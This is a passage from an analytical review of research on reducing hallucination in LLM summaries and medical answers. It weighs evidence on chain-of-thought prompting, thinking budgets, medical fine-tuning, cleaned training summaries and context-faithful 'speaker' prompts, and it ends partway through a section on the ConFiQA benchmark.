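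With two examples, the scores look more consistent, but the two metrics disagree. Every strategy scores higher than the plain prompt on AlignScore, by 0.6 to 5.1 points, but lower on SummaC, by 2.2 to 5.4 points. These results don't justify making three or four requests instead of one, but they also don't show that reasoning prompts do serious harm.

Yuan and Zhang also report a trade-off between quality and faithfulness. Across the 12 methods, BERTScore and AlignScore have a correlation of −0.685 (p = 0.014), so methods whose summaries were closer to the references tended to be less faithful. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between models. The three reasoning models have low BERTScores and fairly high AlignScores. Without them, the correlation among the nine GPT-4.1 methods is only about −0.3, which could easily be due to chance with nine points. The doubtful AlignScores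 affect this figure too.

### Model judges and human readers

Two PhD students used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate five of the methods on their summaries of scientific papers, tables and how-to guides. Yuan and Zhang don't say how many summaries the students rated, but the scores for each kind of document are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests a small sample, perhaps ten documents of each kind. Yuan and Zhang also used G-Eval, in which a GPT model is the judge, with the same criteria.

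| Method | Faithfulness, judge | Faithfulness, humans | Completeness, judge | Completeness, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.97 | 4.22 | 4.93 | 3.82 |
| Choosing among samples | 4.99 | 4.27 | 4.93 | 3.72 |
| Decomposition | 4.98 | 4.22 | 4.95 | 3.83 |
| Extract, then summarize | 4.99 | 3.98 | 4.68 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 4.96 | 4.42 | 4.83 | 4.48 |

The judge rated everything as nearly perfect, with only 0.03 points between its highest and lowest averages for faithfulness. It also gave its lowest score to GPT-5, which the students found most faithful, and a joint highest score to extraction, which they found least faithful. A judge that is too generous could still be useful if it ranked methods correctly, but this one didn't. (Its averages cover all eight datasets, but they are just as high on the three that the students read.)

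This matters for the strategies themselves because two of them depend on a model's evaluation. If a scoring model gives all three candidate summaries full marks for faithfulness, the choice depends only on coverage, coherence and concision. The students' ratings fit this explanation. Choosing among samples improved concision from 4.03 to 4.20, while faithfulness rose by only 0.05 on average and fell slightly on the how-to guides. Iterative refinement stops when the evaluator gives a 5, so a lenient evaluator may approve a flawed first draft.

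The students' scores are probably the most trustworthy in the study, despite the small sample. They support GPT-5's lead and show no clear difference in faithfulness between the plain prompt, decomposition and choosing among samples. The students did not rate the chain-of-thought summaries, so there is no human check on those summaries' low AlignScore.

GPT-5's summaries were also the most complete and the least concise, with a concision score of 3.17 compared with 4.03 for the plain prompt on GPT-4.1. On scientific papers they were about 60% longer. The reference summaries are usually short, so the extra length probably explains part of GPT-5's low similarity scores. Readers who need the details may well prefer the longer summaries.

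### How a condition disappears

One of the how-to guides explains how to julienne vegetables, or cut them into thin sticks. It recommends pieces 2 to 3 inches long for cooking and allows slightly longer ones for eating raw. The cook then stacks the slices and cuts them into sticks between 1/16 and 1/8 of an inch thick.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1's summary kept the condition: "raw pieces can be longer, but cooked ones should be 2–3 inches." With decomposition, the summary gave 2 to 3 inches as the length for all the sticks. Yuan and Zhang attribute the error to the splitting. The merging step works from chunk summaries, so once a chunk summary has shortened "2 to 3 inches if you're cooking" to "2 to 3 inches", the merging prompt may contain no trace of the condition. The merged summary also added that uniform sticks "ensure even cooking and presentation", a reason that the guide does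 not give.

Extraction caused an omission instead. The summary mentioned rectangular chunks and a uniform size but left out the main step, which is stacking the slices and cutting them into sticks. A reader who followed it exactly could end up with blocks of carrot rather than sticks. Such gaps seem to have been common, since the students rated extraction a full point below the plain prompt on completeness.

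Questions can filter a document as extraction does, because a model can easily leave out a fact that no question covers. The model judge was lenient, but it still gave question-and-answer summaries only about 2 out of 5 for completeness on novel chapters and on sets of news stories. Four to eight questions may be too few for a chapter.

The reference summary for the vegetable guide makes the same mistake as decomposition. It includes the instruction to chop the vegetable into chunks 2 to 3 inches long but omits the condition about raw vegetables. A summary that drops this condition therefore matches the reference better than one that keeps it, even though it is less faithful to the source. This makes such references risky targets for fine-tuning.

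The effect of decomposition seems to depend on the document. On the how-to guides, the students rated its faithfulness 4.15, against 4.60 for the plain prompt. On tables, decomposition scored higher, at 4.30 against 3.90. The samples are small, but splitting could plausibly do damage in guides full of "if" clauses. Splitting is still necessary when a document is too long for the model to read at once, but none of these documents came close to GPT-4.1's limit of about a million tokens.

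### Thinking budgets

Yuan and Zhang varied GPT-5's thinking budget, a user setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers, from minimal to high on how-to guides, scientific papers and tables. Faithfulness fell as reasoning increased, steeply on AlignScore and more mildly on SummaC, while similarity to the references hardly changed. They suggest that the model overthinks the source and fills gaps that a summary should leave open.

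They attribute GPT-5's lead to its internal reasoning, but if GPT-5 was more faithful when it reasoned less, reasoning is unlikely to be the cause. The other two reasoning models scored below plain GPT-4.1 on both faithfulness metrics when the prompt had no examples. GPT-5 is also newer and was trained differently, and its wording stayed slightly closer to the source's than GPT-4.1's did, which tends to raise scores such as SummaC. GPT-5 does not lead on every test, and on Vectara's leaderboard it hallucinated in more than 10% of its summaries.

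The same experiment on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave mixed results. It used the plain prompt with reasoning budgets of 0, 256 and 1,024 tokens.

| Documents | AlignScore at 0, 256 and 1,024 tokens | SummaC at 0, 256 and 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 49.2, 61.6, 52.8 | 32.2, 32.8, 31.8 |
| Scientific papers | 87.8, 97.6, 74.7 | 48.3, 47.6, 53.2 |
| Tables | 98.9, 99.4, 98.7 | 30.7, 29.4, 29.6 |

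The middle budget has the best AlignScore in every row, but the metrics conflict on scientific papers, where the largest budget has the worst AlignScore and the best SummaC. No human ratings are available to show which metric is more accurate about faithfulness there, so it is unclear whether a little reasoning helps and a lot hurts. Even the largest budget was only about 750 words of reasoning.

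A test with known right answers avoids the problem of unreliable metrics. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) built questions about small artificial worlds whose full state a program tracks. A hallucination is any answer that is false in that world. The three settings are gridworlds (game-like maps with doors, fires and floods), chess positions, and long logs of commands that a software agent ran on a Linux computer. The table gives hallucination rates without reasoning and at the highest reasoning level tested in each setting, which for chess was only medium.

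| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds | 7.2% → 8.1% | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Chess | 39.7% → 19.8% | 48.3% → 0.3% |
| Command logs | 20.8% → 13.8% | 13.6% → 4.7% |

Reasoning didn't help either model overall in the gridworlds. Sonnet's error rate in predicting the effects of events, such as which tiles a flood will cover, rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. Reasoning did help a great deal in chess and the command logs. Part of that gain may come from the test conditions, because models without reasoning had only 256 tokens for each answer, which left little room to work anything out.

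None of these tasks is summarization, but the command logs come closest because the model has to find facts in up to 60,000 characters of messy text. On questions about values directly visible in the log, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 82% without reasoning to 99% or more at every level of reasoning. Reasoning was less dependable when the log didn't contain the answer. GPT-5.5 recognized this 81% of the time without reasoning, 77% at the medium level and 84% at the high level. Performance at finding facts and at noticing their absence also diverged in the tests of long documents, so a model's handling of unanswerable questions still needs to be checked, even with a bigger thinking budget.

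### Reasoning steps for news timelines

Chain-of-thought prompting has brought gains in medicine, and the strongest evidence for it in summarization comes from news timelines. In *NTS-CoT*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed reasoning steps for a task in which the model reads many articles on a topic and lists key dates, each with a short summary. They first had volunteers check ordinary model summaries. The volunteers found that 28.6% of the summaries of single articles contained unfaithful content and 23.7% of the summaries for a date left out important information.

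Their system has three stages:

1. For each article, the model answers five questions in writing. What happened, who was involved, where, when, and with what result? It then writes a one-sentence summary from the article and its answers.
2. The system groups summaries of the same event and ranks the dates by how often the articles mention them and how many summaries describe the event.
3. For each chosen date, the model drafts a summary, lists causal links between the reports, and edits the draft to include them.

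The third stage can restore a missing reason. In one case, the draft recorded only that Yemeni president Saleh had arrived in the United States. The list of causal links connected the trip to medical treatment, and the edited version added that reason.

The five questions cover nearly the same topics as the checklist in Yuan and Zhang's chain-of-thought prompt for news. The main difference is that here the model writes down its answers, so it can use them in the summary. The model is also much smaller, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the prompts include a solved example.

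Lyu and colleagues measured overlap with timelines written by experts, on three datasets. These are the scores for shared words:

| Method | T17 | Crisis | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction | 0.097 | 0.068 | 0.048 |
| Simple instruction and one solved example | 0.110 | 0.091 | 0.068 |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 0.089 | 0.059 | 0.050 |
| NTS-CoT | 0.116 | 0.094 | 0.075 |

The paper emphasizes gains of up to 23.4% over LLM-TLS, an earlier timeline system that also uses a language model. The gains over a simple instruction are larger, but most of them come from the solved example. Adding the example alone raised the score on the Crisis dataset from 0.068 to 0.091, and all the reasoning steps together added another 0.003. The steps helped more with dates, raising the date accuracy score on the same dataset from 0.271 with the example alone to 0.305 with the full system. Ordinary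 chain-of-thought, with no example and no tailored questions, scored below the simple instruction on two of the three datasets.

When Lyu and colleagues replaced the five questions with a simple instruction, the T17 score fell from 0.116 to 0.092, though this also removed the solved example for that stage. Removing the causal analysis changed the scores by 0.003 at most. The system's gains were smaller on other models. On T17, ChatGLM3-6B improved from 0.092 to 0.093 and Qwen2.5-7B from 0.106 to 0.109.

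Word overlap is a poor measure of hallucination because one wrong word can reverse a summary's meaning. For example, the US Senate acquitted President Bill Clinton on 12 February 1999. LLM-TLS generated a sentence in which the Senate voted to convict him, while NTS-CoT generated one with the correct verdict. The two sentences share many words.

Human readers therefore provide stronger evidence. Three students compared 217 pairs of summaries, each pair containing one from NTS-CoT and one from LLM-TLS for the same date. They preferred NTS-CoT for faithfulness in 67.7% of cases and for completeness in 54.4%. The advantage in faithfulness is substantial, but the two systems differ in more than their reasoning steps, and the students did not compare NTS-CoT with the version that had only a solved example. At most, the results show that written answers to specific questions can help a small model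 stay accurate when it combines many articles. It is unknown whether they would help a much stronger model summarize a single document.

### Errors that are harder to detect

Reasoning can also make the remaining hallucinations harder to catch. Many automatic detectors use the model's uncertainty. A model often assigns lower probability to its words when it hallucinates than when it is correct, so a detector can flag those words for checking.

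Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested whether this signal survives chain-of-thought prompting. They began with multiple-choice questions, where the probability of each option is easy to read. They measured the signal with AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

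| Model and questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 80.8 → 91.6 | 80.0 → 76.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science (ARC-Challenge) | 90.5 → 97.7 | 86.0 → 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, science (ARC-Challenge) | 67.4 → 87.9 | 78.2 → 70.2 |

Chain-of-thought made the models more accurate, but also more confident when they were wrong. This is because a wrong answer may follow from a mistake in the reasoning $z$ and so have a high probability given that reasoning, $p_\theta(y \mid s, q, z)$. A detector that examines only the final answer relies on this probability. In one example, a model wrongly answered that the Earth is closest to the Sun "during the summer" (the closest point is in January). A detector gave this answer a high hallucination score when the model answered directly, but only an average one when the model reasoned through several steps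 first.

For these questions, the reduction in errors is probably worth the weaker detection. On MMLU, Llama's errors fell from about 19 per 100 answers to about 8. A detector that missed 30% of the errors before would have let through about six. It would now have to miss about 70% to let through as many, and a fall in AUROC from 80 to 76 is far too small to cause that.

Chain-of-thought prompting helps less in summarization than in question answering. When Cheng and colleagues had the same Llama model summarize news articles, chain-of-thought lowered the summaries' similarity in meaning to the references from 91.8 to 91.1 and raised their word overlap from 22.1 to 23.3. If it also makes hallucinations harder to detect in summaries, as it does in answers to questions, there is little improvement in quality to offset that. Detectors that compare several outputs for the same input were less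 affected by chain-of-thought than those based on the model's internal signals or stated certainty, but they require running the model several times.

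## Prompted general models and specialized models in medicine

Chain-of-thought prompting looks much better in medicine than in summarization. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested 11 models on seven tasks and found that chain-of-thought prompting reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave hallucination-free responses 87.6% of the time when it received only the question, and more than 97% of the time with chain-of-thought prompting. The median share of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for models with extra medical training.

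The comparison doesn't establish that prompting a general model works better than fine-tuning a specialized one. The medical models are mostly built on older or smaller base models, and their extra training covered medical knowledge rather than faithfulness to a source document.

### What the seven tasks measure

The tasks come from Med-HALT, a benchmark from 2023.

| Task | What the model receives | What it has to do |
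|---|---|---|
| False confidence | A medical question and a randomly suggested answer | Judge whether the answer is right and explain why |
| None of the above | A multiple-choice question with no correct option | Notice that every option is wrong |
| Fake questions | A nonsensical medical question | Recognize it as nonsense |
| Abstract to link | The abstract of an article in PubMed, a database of medical research | Give the article's web address |
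| Title to link | An article's title | Give its web address |
| Link to title | An article's web address | Give its title |
| Number to title | An article's PubMed number | Give its title |

The three question tasks test medical knowledge and reasoning, and the four PubMed tasks test memory. None of them supplies a document that contains the answer. The task that supplies an abstract asks for its web address, which the abstract doesn't include. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model states false answers as fact, not whether it stays faithful to a source.

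The chain-of-thought prompt was the question followed by "Let's think step by step." This can help when the correct option is missing, because a model that checks the options one at a time can find that they are all wrong. It should help much less with PubMed numbers, which are arbitrary and so have to be memorized. These results don't contradict Yuan and Zhang's results on summarization.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors fell from 12.4% to under 3%, a surprisingly large gain for a model that was already a reasoning model. The instruction may have made it check the options more thoroughly, or may only have changed how it laid out its answers.

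In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, a correct response earned one point and an incorrect one lost a quarter of a point. A model with accuracy $a$ therefore scored

$$S = a - 0.25(1 - a) = 1.25a - 0.25$$

This formula penalizes a model as much for abstaining as for inventing a web address, even though abstaining is the best response on the memory tasks when the model can't look up the article.

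Kim and colleagues also let the models search the web for sources. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 hallucinated least with search, while DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini gained little from it.

High scores on Med-HALT don't carry over to harder clinical material. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) planted traps such as fabricated data and non-existent guidelines in medical conversations and case reports. The best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4, hallucinated in 29.1% of cases, and some open models did so in more than 57%.

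### Errors in reading case records

In one part of their study, Kim and colleagues did supply a source. They gave five general models 20 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and asked them to put the events of each case in order, explain what the laboratory results meant for the patient's symptoms, and suggest possible diagnoses. Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent experience then marked the hallucinations in the responses.

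Hallucination rates varied by model, reaching 24.6% for ordering events, 18.7% for laboratory results and 22% for diagnosis. Kim and colleagues describe diagnosis as the task with the fewest hallucinations, which they find notable because it seems to require the most inference. However, the ranges for these tasks overlap heavily.

Kim and colleagues also report that physicians traced 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than to gaps in medical knowledge. A model might correctly describe what a drug does but say it was given before the symptom it was prescribed for appeared. If most errors are of this kind, training on more medical text won't fix them, but better reasoning might. They therefore conclude that safety comes from reasoning ability and the broad knowledge that large-scale training provides, not from narrow specialization.

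The physicians' figure is weaker support for this than it looks. Two of the three requests asked about the order of events or the link between test results and symptoms, so many of the errors were bound to be temporal or causal. An annotator also sees only the finished answer, and cannot tell whether a model that put two events in the wrong order reasoned badly about time or misread a date.

Some of the failures were omissions. One model's timeline left out a patient's history of oxycodone and cocaine use, and another answer didn't mention a sharply raised lactate level, a sign that the body's tissues are short of oxygen. A model also inaccurately reported an irregular pulse among a patient's emergency-room findings. This was a hallucination in the strict sense because it misstated the record rather than omitting part of it.

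### Unequal base models

In the first version of the study, the medical models PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca hallucinated about 60% of the time. Both are based on Meta's original 2023 Llama, while the models they were compared with included OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0. The later version added MedGemma, which Google built from its open Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. MedGemma's rate of hallucination-free responses ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%. Isolating the effect of medical training would require comparing MedGemma with Gemma 3 under the same prompt, not with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

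Some of the older medical models also have trouble following instructions. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, found that the medical models PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and Meditron-7B produced no comprehensible output until the researchers rearranged the prompt. Even then, PMC-LLaMA answered only 2.3% of one set of multiple-choice questions correctly, far below random guessing. A model that can't produce an answer in the right form will appear to hallucinate constantly, regardless of what it knows about medicine.

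Dorfner and colleagues compared medical models with general models from the same family on case questions from two medical journals. Each cell gives the general model's accuracy first, then the medical model's.

| General model → medical model | JAMA cases | NEJM cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B → OpenBioLLM-70B | 65.0% → 66.4% | 74.6% → 74.1% |
| Llama 3 8B → OpenBioLLM-8B | 57.1% → 17.9% | 64.3% → 30.0% |
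| Llama 2 70B → Med42-70B | 45.7% → 52.9% | 43.5% → 56.5% |
| Mistral 7B → BioMistral-7B | 52.1% → 27.9% | 46.4% → 37.2% |
| Mistral 7B → JSL-MedMNX-7B | 52.1% → 53.6% | 46.4% → 46.7% |

The collapses in OpenBioLLM-8B and BioMistral-7B may have more to do with the models they started from than with medicine. The comparison used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, but OpenBioLLM-8B started from Llama 3 8B without instruction tuning, and BioMistral-7B started from an earlier Mistral model.

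*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared each of ten medical models with the model it started from, choosing the best prompt and solved examples for every model separately. Using one fixed prompt for all of them made medical training look more useful than it was. On questions about clinical notes, with three solved examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons, significantly worse in 56.7%, and tied in the rest.

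They then fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. The medical models now averaged 1.6 points higher in accuracy on questions of medical knowledge, but had no overall advantage on clinical notes. Much of their medical training was on research articles, which read very differently from a doctor's hurried notes.

So medical models still do worse in a fair comparison, but the gap is much smaller and less consistent than the 25-point gap between Kim and colleagues' medians. Jeong and colleagues' result also covers only one kind of fine-tuning. They used multiple-choice questions, in which a model can't add an unsupported detail as it can in a summary.

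### Medical training and faithfulness training

The usual way to make a medical model is to continue the base model's original training on medical text. For an article with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{domain}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

This loss does not include a source $s$. It rewards the model for predicting how medical articles tend to continue, but not for keeping to a particular patient's record. Some developers add exam questions with correct answers. Most of these questions come without a document, so they train the model to answer from memory, which a faithful summarizer must avoid. Training on unfamiliar facts can also increase hallucination.

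Faithfulness training uses different data, in which each example pairs a source with an output that contains only what the source supports. The subject of the examples matters less than whether each output stays within its source.

Dorfner and colleagues ran LongHealth, a test based on 20 long fictional patient records. Llama 3 70B answered 81.7% of the ordinary questions about a record correctly, and its medical version, OpenBioLLM-70B, answered 80.2%. When the record didn't contain the information, Llama scored 91.7% and OpenBioLLM only 62.9%. After medical training, the model found facts almost as well but was much worse at recognizing when they were missing. Medical training doesn't always have this effect, since JSL-MedMNX-7B did better than Mistral 7B on the missing-information questions and worse on the others.

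Medical training may also help models use documents. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no health questions and told them to answer from an attached document. When the document was correct, the medical model Meditron3-8B answered correctly 91.1% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the Llama 3.1 model it was based on. When the document was wrong, Meditron3 still answered correctly 60.8% of the time, compared with 37.8% for Llama.

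Zhang and colleagues count both results as strengths, and both are good for patients, but a model that gives the right answer when given a wrong document has disregarded its source. If every incorrect answer to a wrong document counts as following it, Meditron3 followed wrong documents 39.2% of the time and Llama 62.2%. Averaged over correct and wrong documents, the two models were about equally faithful to their documents, at 65% and 66%. The result for medical training is clearer in a second pair, made from Qwen2.5-7B, where the medical version followed both correct and wrong documents more often than the original.

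### Cleaning the training summaries

*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) directly tested training for faithfulness, using notes from a Boston hospital. The task was to turn the doctors' account of a patient's stay into a plain-language summary for the patient to take home.

Doctors had already written such summaries, but the summaries often included facts that weren't in the source. A doctor may remember something from the ward or know about a change made just before discharge. Including these facts is normal and usually not a mistake, but a model trained on the summaries learns to add facts that aren't in its source.

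Two medical students in their final year labelled these additions in 100 summaries. They sorted unsupported facts into nine kinds, and had separate labels for facts that contradicted the source and facts that were medically incorrect. They allowed general advice such as "take your medications as prescribed", even when the source didn't mention it. Each student worked alone before they agreed on final labels. The researchers then removed or replaced the labelled passages to make a cleaned set.

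They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B with LoRA, once on the original 100 summaries and once on the cleaned ones. They also prompted GPT-4 with five original examples, five cleaned examples or none. Each of the five systems summarized the same 20 new cases, and the students labelled these summaries without knowing which system had produced them. The table gives averages per summary.

| System | Hallucinations | Missing key facts | Length in words |
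|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on originals | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on cleaned summaries | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, five original examples | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, five cleaned examples | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Cleaning the training data cut Llama's hallucinations by 40%. The summaries didn't get noticeably shorter or leave out more, so the gain didn't come from saying less. Both training sets covered the same medical subject matter and differed only in how well the summaries matched their sources. However, there were only 20 cases and results varied widely between them. The difference is only about one and a half times its standard error, treating the two sets of summaries as independent, so a reduction is plausible but its size is uncertain.

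GPT-4 produced more hallucinations when its prompt included five original summaries as examples than when it included none. With five cleaned summaries, it produced about as many as with no examples. A few flawed examples in a prompt may therefore pass on their flaws, as training data does.

GPT-4 with a simple prompt produced far fewer hallucinations and omissions than the fine-tuned Llama 2. This comparison again involves two different base models. The experiment has no results for Llama 2 with a prompt alone, so it can't show whether fine-tuning on 100 cleaned examples helped that model more than a good prompt would have. GPT-4 was still clearly the better choice for a hospital choosing between the two systems as they stood in early 2024.

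Models fine-tuned on the right task can still make many errors. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* covers summaries of reports on mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from an artery in the brain. The four models whose hallucinations it discusses had hallucination rates of 23–25%. Naming the wrong side of the body accounted for 45% of the hallucinations, and naming the wrong reopened vessel for 31%. Mistral-7B and its medical version, BioMistral-7B, both made such mistakes. Fine-tuning may have done so little to prevent these errors because the training loss gives a word such as "left" no extra weight.

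### Inference in notes from consultations

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Differences in models, documents, and the definition of an error all contribute to that range.

Suppose a patient tells a doctor, "I've been on insulin since I was nine," and the model's note lists type 1 diabetes. A strict reader would mark the diagnosis as a hallucination because the patient never named the disease, but most doctors would consider the note competent.

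*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) measured how much the scoring criteria affect the hallucination rate. A model judge scored the same notes from 100 consultations under two sets of criteria. It flagged 35.2% of the content as hallucinated under literal criteria and 9.1% under criteria that accepted sound clinical inference. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. Because the notes were the same, the 26-point difference came from the criteria. The literal score was clearly far too high by the annotators' standard, although similar averages don't prove that the judge and the annotators objected to the same statements.

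A prompt meant to reduce hallucination in clinical notes, such as "include only what the patient said", might greatly improve a score that counts inferences as hallucinations, but it could do so by removing inferences that doctors want. A fair comparison of successive prompts would have to set the rules on inference beforehand and count omissions for each prompt.

### A reasoning step before a fine-tuned summarizer

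Prompting and fine-tuning can also work together. *Overview of the PerAnsSumm 2025 Shared Task on Perspective-aware Healthcare Answer Summarization* (Agarwal, Akhtar and Yadav, 2025) describes a competition in which teams summarized answers from an online health forum. Such answers mix facts, personal stories and advice. The systems had to find passages of five types (information, causes, suggestions, experiences and questions) and summarize each type that was present.

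The entry from LMU Munich, by Agustoslu (2025), in *LMU at PerAnsSumm 2025*, used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA fine-tuning on the competition's 2,236 training examples. This model wrote the summaries in all four versions of the system. The versions differed in what it received:

- the forum answers alone
- the answers and one solved example
- passages that the same fine-tuned model had picked out by type
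- passages that an untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama had picked out with a chain-of-thought prompt

The chain-of-thought prompt, a variant of the SumCoT method, contained five questions of the form "What are the important suggestions in these answers?" and the phrase "Let's think step by step." The model wrote out its answers, as in Lyu and colleagues' timeline system.

The relevance score below averages several measures of similarity to reference summaries, mostly word overlap. The factuality score averages AlignScore and SummaC.

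| Input to the fine-tuned 8B model | Relevance | AlignScore | SummaC | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 0.255 | 0.324 | 0.240 | 0.282 |
| With one solved example | 0.214 | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Passages from the 8B model | 0.222 | 0.325 | 0.227 | 0.276 |
| Passages from the 70B model with SumCoT | 0.216 | 0.356 | 0.247 | 0.302 |

Compared with fine-tuning alone, SumCoT raised factuality by 7% and lowered relevance by 15%, which Agustoslu presents as a trade-off between factual accuracy and similarity to the references. In the third version, where the 8B model chose the passages passed to the summarizer, relevance fell by nearly as much but factuality didn't improve. This suggests instead that the loss of similarity comes mainly from the extraction step, and the gain in factuality from better extraction.

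The 70B model's better extraction could be due to the reasoning prompt or to its size, almost nine times that of the fine-tuned 8B model. Agustoslu didn't test the 70B model without the prompt, so the two effects can't be separated. The 8B model was also a poor choice for picking out passages, since it had been trained only to write summaries.

Adding the solved example worsened every score except one measure of similarity in meaning. This is weak evidence about few-shot prompting in general, because the model had already learned the task from thousands of examples, and no version used an untuned model to write summaries. The example was chosen at random and may mostly have interfered with what the model had learned.

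The gain from SumCoT is small and rests on 50 test cases, which Agustoslu also used to compare the four versions. The entry came 15th for factuality. Its most useful feature may be that a large model without fine-tuning reads the source and a small fine-tuned model writes in the required format. But if the writing model received only the extracted passages, it couldn't correct errors in them.

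## Answering from a document that contradicts what the model remembers

A knowledge conflict, like the wrong documents in the HealthContradict test, shows whether a model answers from its source or from memory. Take this invented passage:

> Kenya is a country in East Africa. Its capital, Mombasa, is the seat of the national parliament.

If a prompt includes a document that says Mombasa is the capital of Kenya, a model faithful to that document answers "Mombasa" when asked for the capital. But a model may answer "Nairobi" instead, because its training text named Nairobi as the capital many times.

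Few people want a model to repeat a false capital. In practice the document is more often right and the memory out of date. When a passage named Elon Musk as the chief executive of Twitter, GPT-3.5 still answered Jack Dorsey. Researchers use false passages because they can make them in bulk and know in advance what the model will remember. (Claims that a model's safety training has taught it to reject are a separate problem.)

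The choice between prompting and fine-tuning seems to matter much less when the document agrees with the model's stored knowledge. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes. When there was no conflict, GPT-4o scored at least 90% whether it was given a plain prompt, prompted with chain-of-thought, or fine-tuned on 160 examples.

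### Attributing the passage to a speaker

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, proposed turning the passage into something a person said. Applied to the example, their prompt reads:

> Bob said, "Kenya is a country in East Africa. Its capital, Mombasa, is the seat of the national parliament." Q: What is the capital of Kenya in Bob's opinion?

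Like extracting sentences before summarizing, this reformulates the task. Zhou and colleagues reason by analogy with people, who can answer a factual question from memory but have to consult Bob's words to report his opinion. In training text, "Nairobi" nearly always follows a question about Kenya's capital, whereas the answer to a question about Bob's opinion depends on what Bob said. The new wording should therefore make "Mombasa" more probable. Zhou and colleagues measured only the model's answers, so they didn't test this explanation.

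The main test used questions that people had typed into Google, paired with Wikipedia passages. Zhou and colleagues kept the questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without a passage, then replaced the answer in each passage with another name of the same type. One altered passage credited the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show to Bosco instead of Lady Gaga. If $p_o$ is the share of responses containing the original answer and $p_s$ the share containing the substitute, the memorization ratio is

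$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

A model that always follows the passage has a ratio of zero. The table gives the ratio for GPT-3.5 with and without solved examples in the prompt.

| Prompt | No examples | Ordinary examples | Examples with altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| Question ends "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Question ends "in Bob's opinion" | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
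| Bob, plus a written instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Without examples, most of the gain came from tying the question to the text, and presenting the text as a statement by a narrator named Bob added a few more points. The choice of examples mattered even more. In an ordinary example, the passage and the model's memory agree, so the example doesn't show which to prefer, and it may even suggest that memory is good enough. An example with an altered fact shows that the answer should come from the passage.

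When the passage was true, the speaker prompt lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy only slightly, from 92.1% with the plain prompt to 90.5% with Bob and the instruction. The prompt also helped when the passage was irrelevant. In a set of 113 multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 chose "I don't know" for 30.6% of the unanswerable ones with the plain prompt and 87.8% with the full speaker prompt, and it still got every answerable question right.

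With the speaker prompt and three solved examples, the smaller Llama 2 7B recognized 91.8% of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 43.5% of the answerable ones, down from 88.7% without the examples.

### How ConFiQA tests the conflict

Later tests of the speaker prompt mostly use ConFiQA, a benchmark introduced in *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built it from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and chose facts about the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages so that models would probably remember them. GPT-4 wrote a true passage around each fact, and the researchers then replaced every mention of the true name with a false one, leaving the rest unchanged.

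The benchmark has three sets of 6,000 questions:

- QA questions take one step, and the passage contains one false fact.
- MR questions take two to four steps, with one false fact along the way.
- MC questions also take two to four steps, but every fact in the chain is false.

One MC question asks for the head of state of the footballer Bobby Moore's country of citizenship. Moore was British, so a model relying on memory answers Charles III. In the passage, however, Moore is a citizen of the United States, and Željko Komšić leads that country. To reach the faithful answer, Komšić, a model has to accept both false claims.

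Bi and colleagues compared the speaker prompt, with an added instruction, against two kinds of training. For SFT, they used reasoning that led from the false facts to the passage's answer. For DPO, they paired that reasoning with reasoning that led from the true facts to the remembered answer. The table shows the percentage of QA responses that gave the passage's answer without also giving the remembered one or denying the passage.

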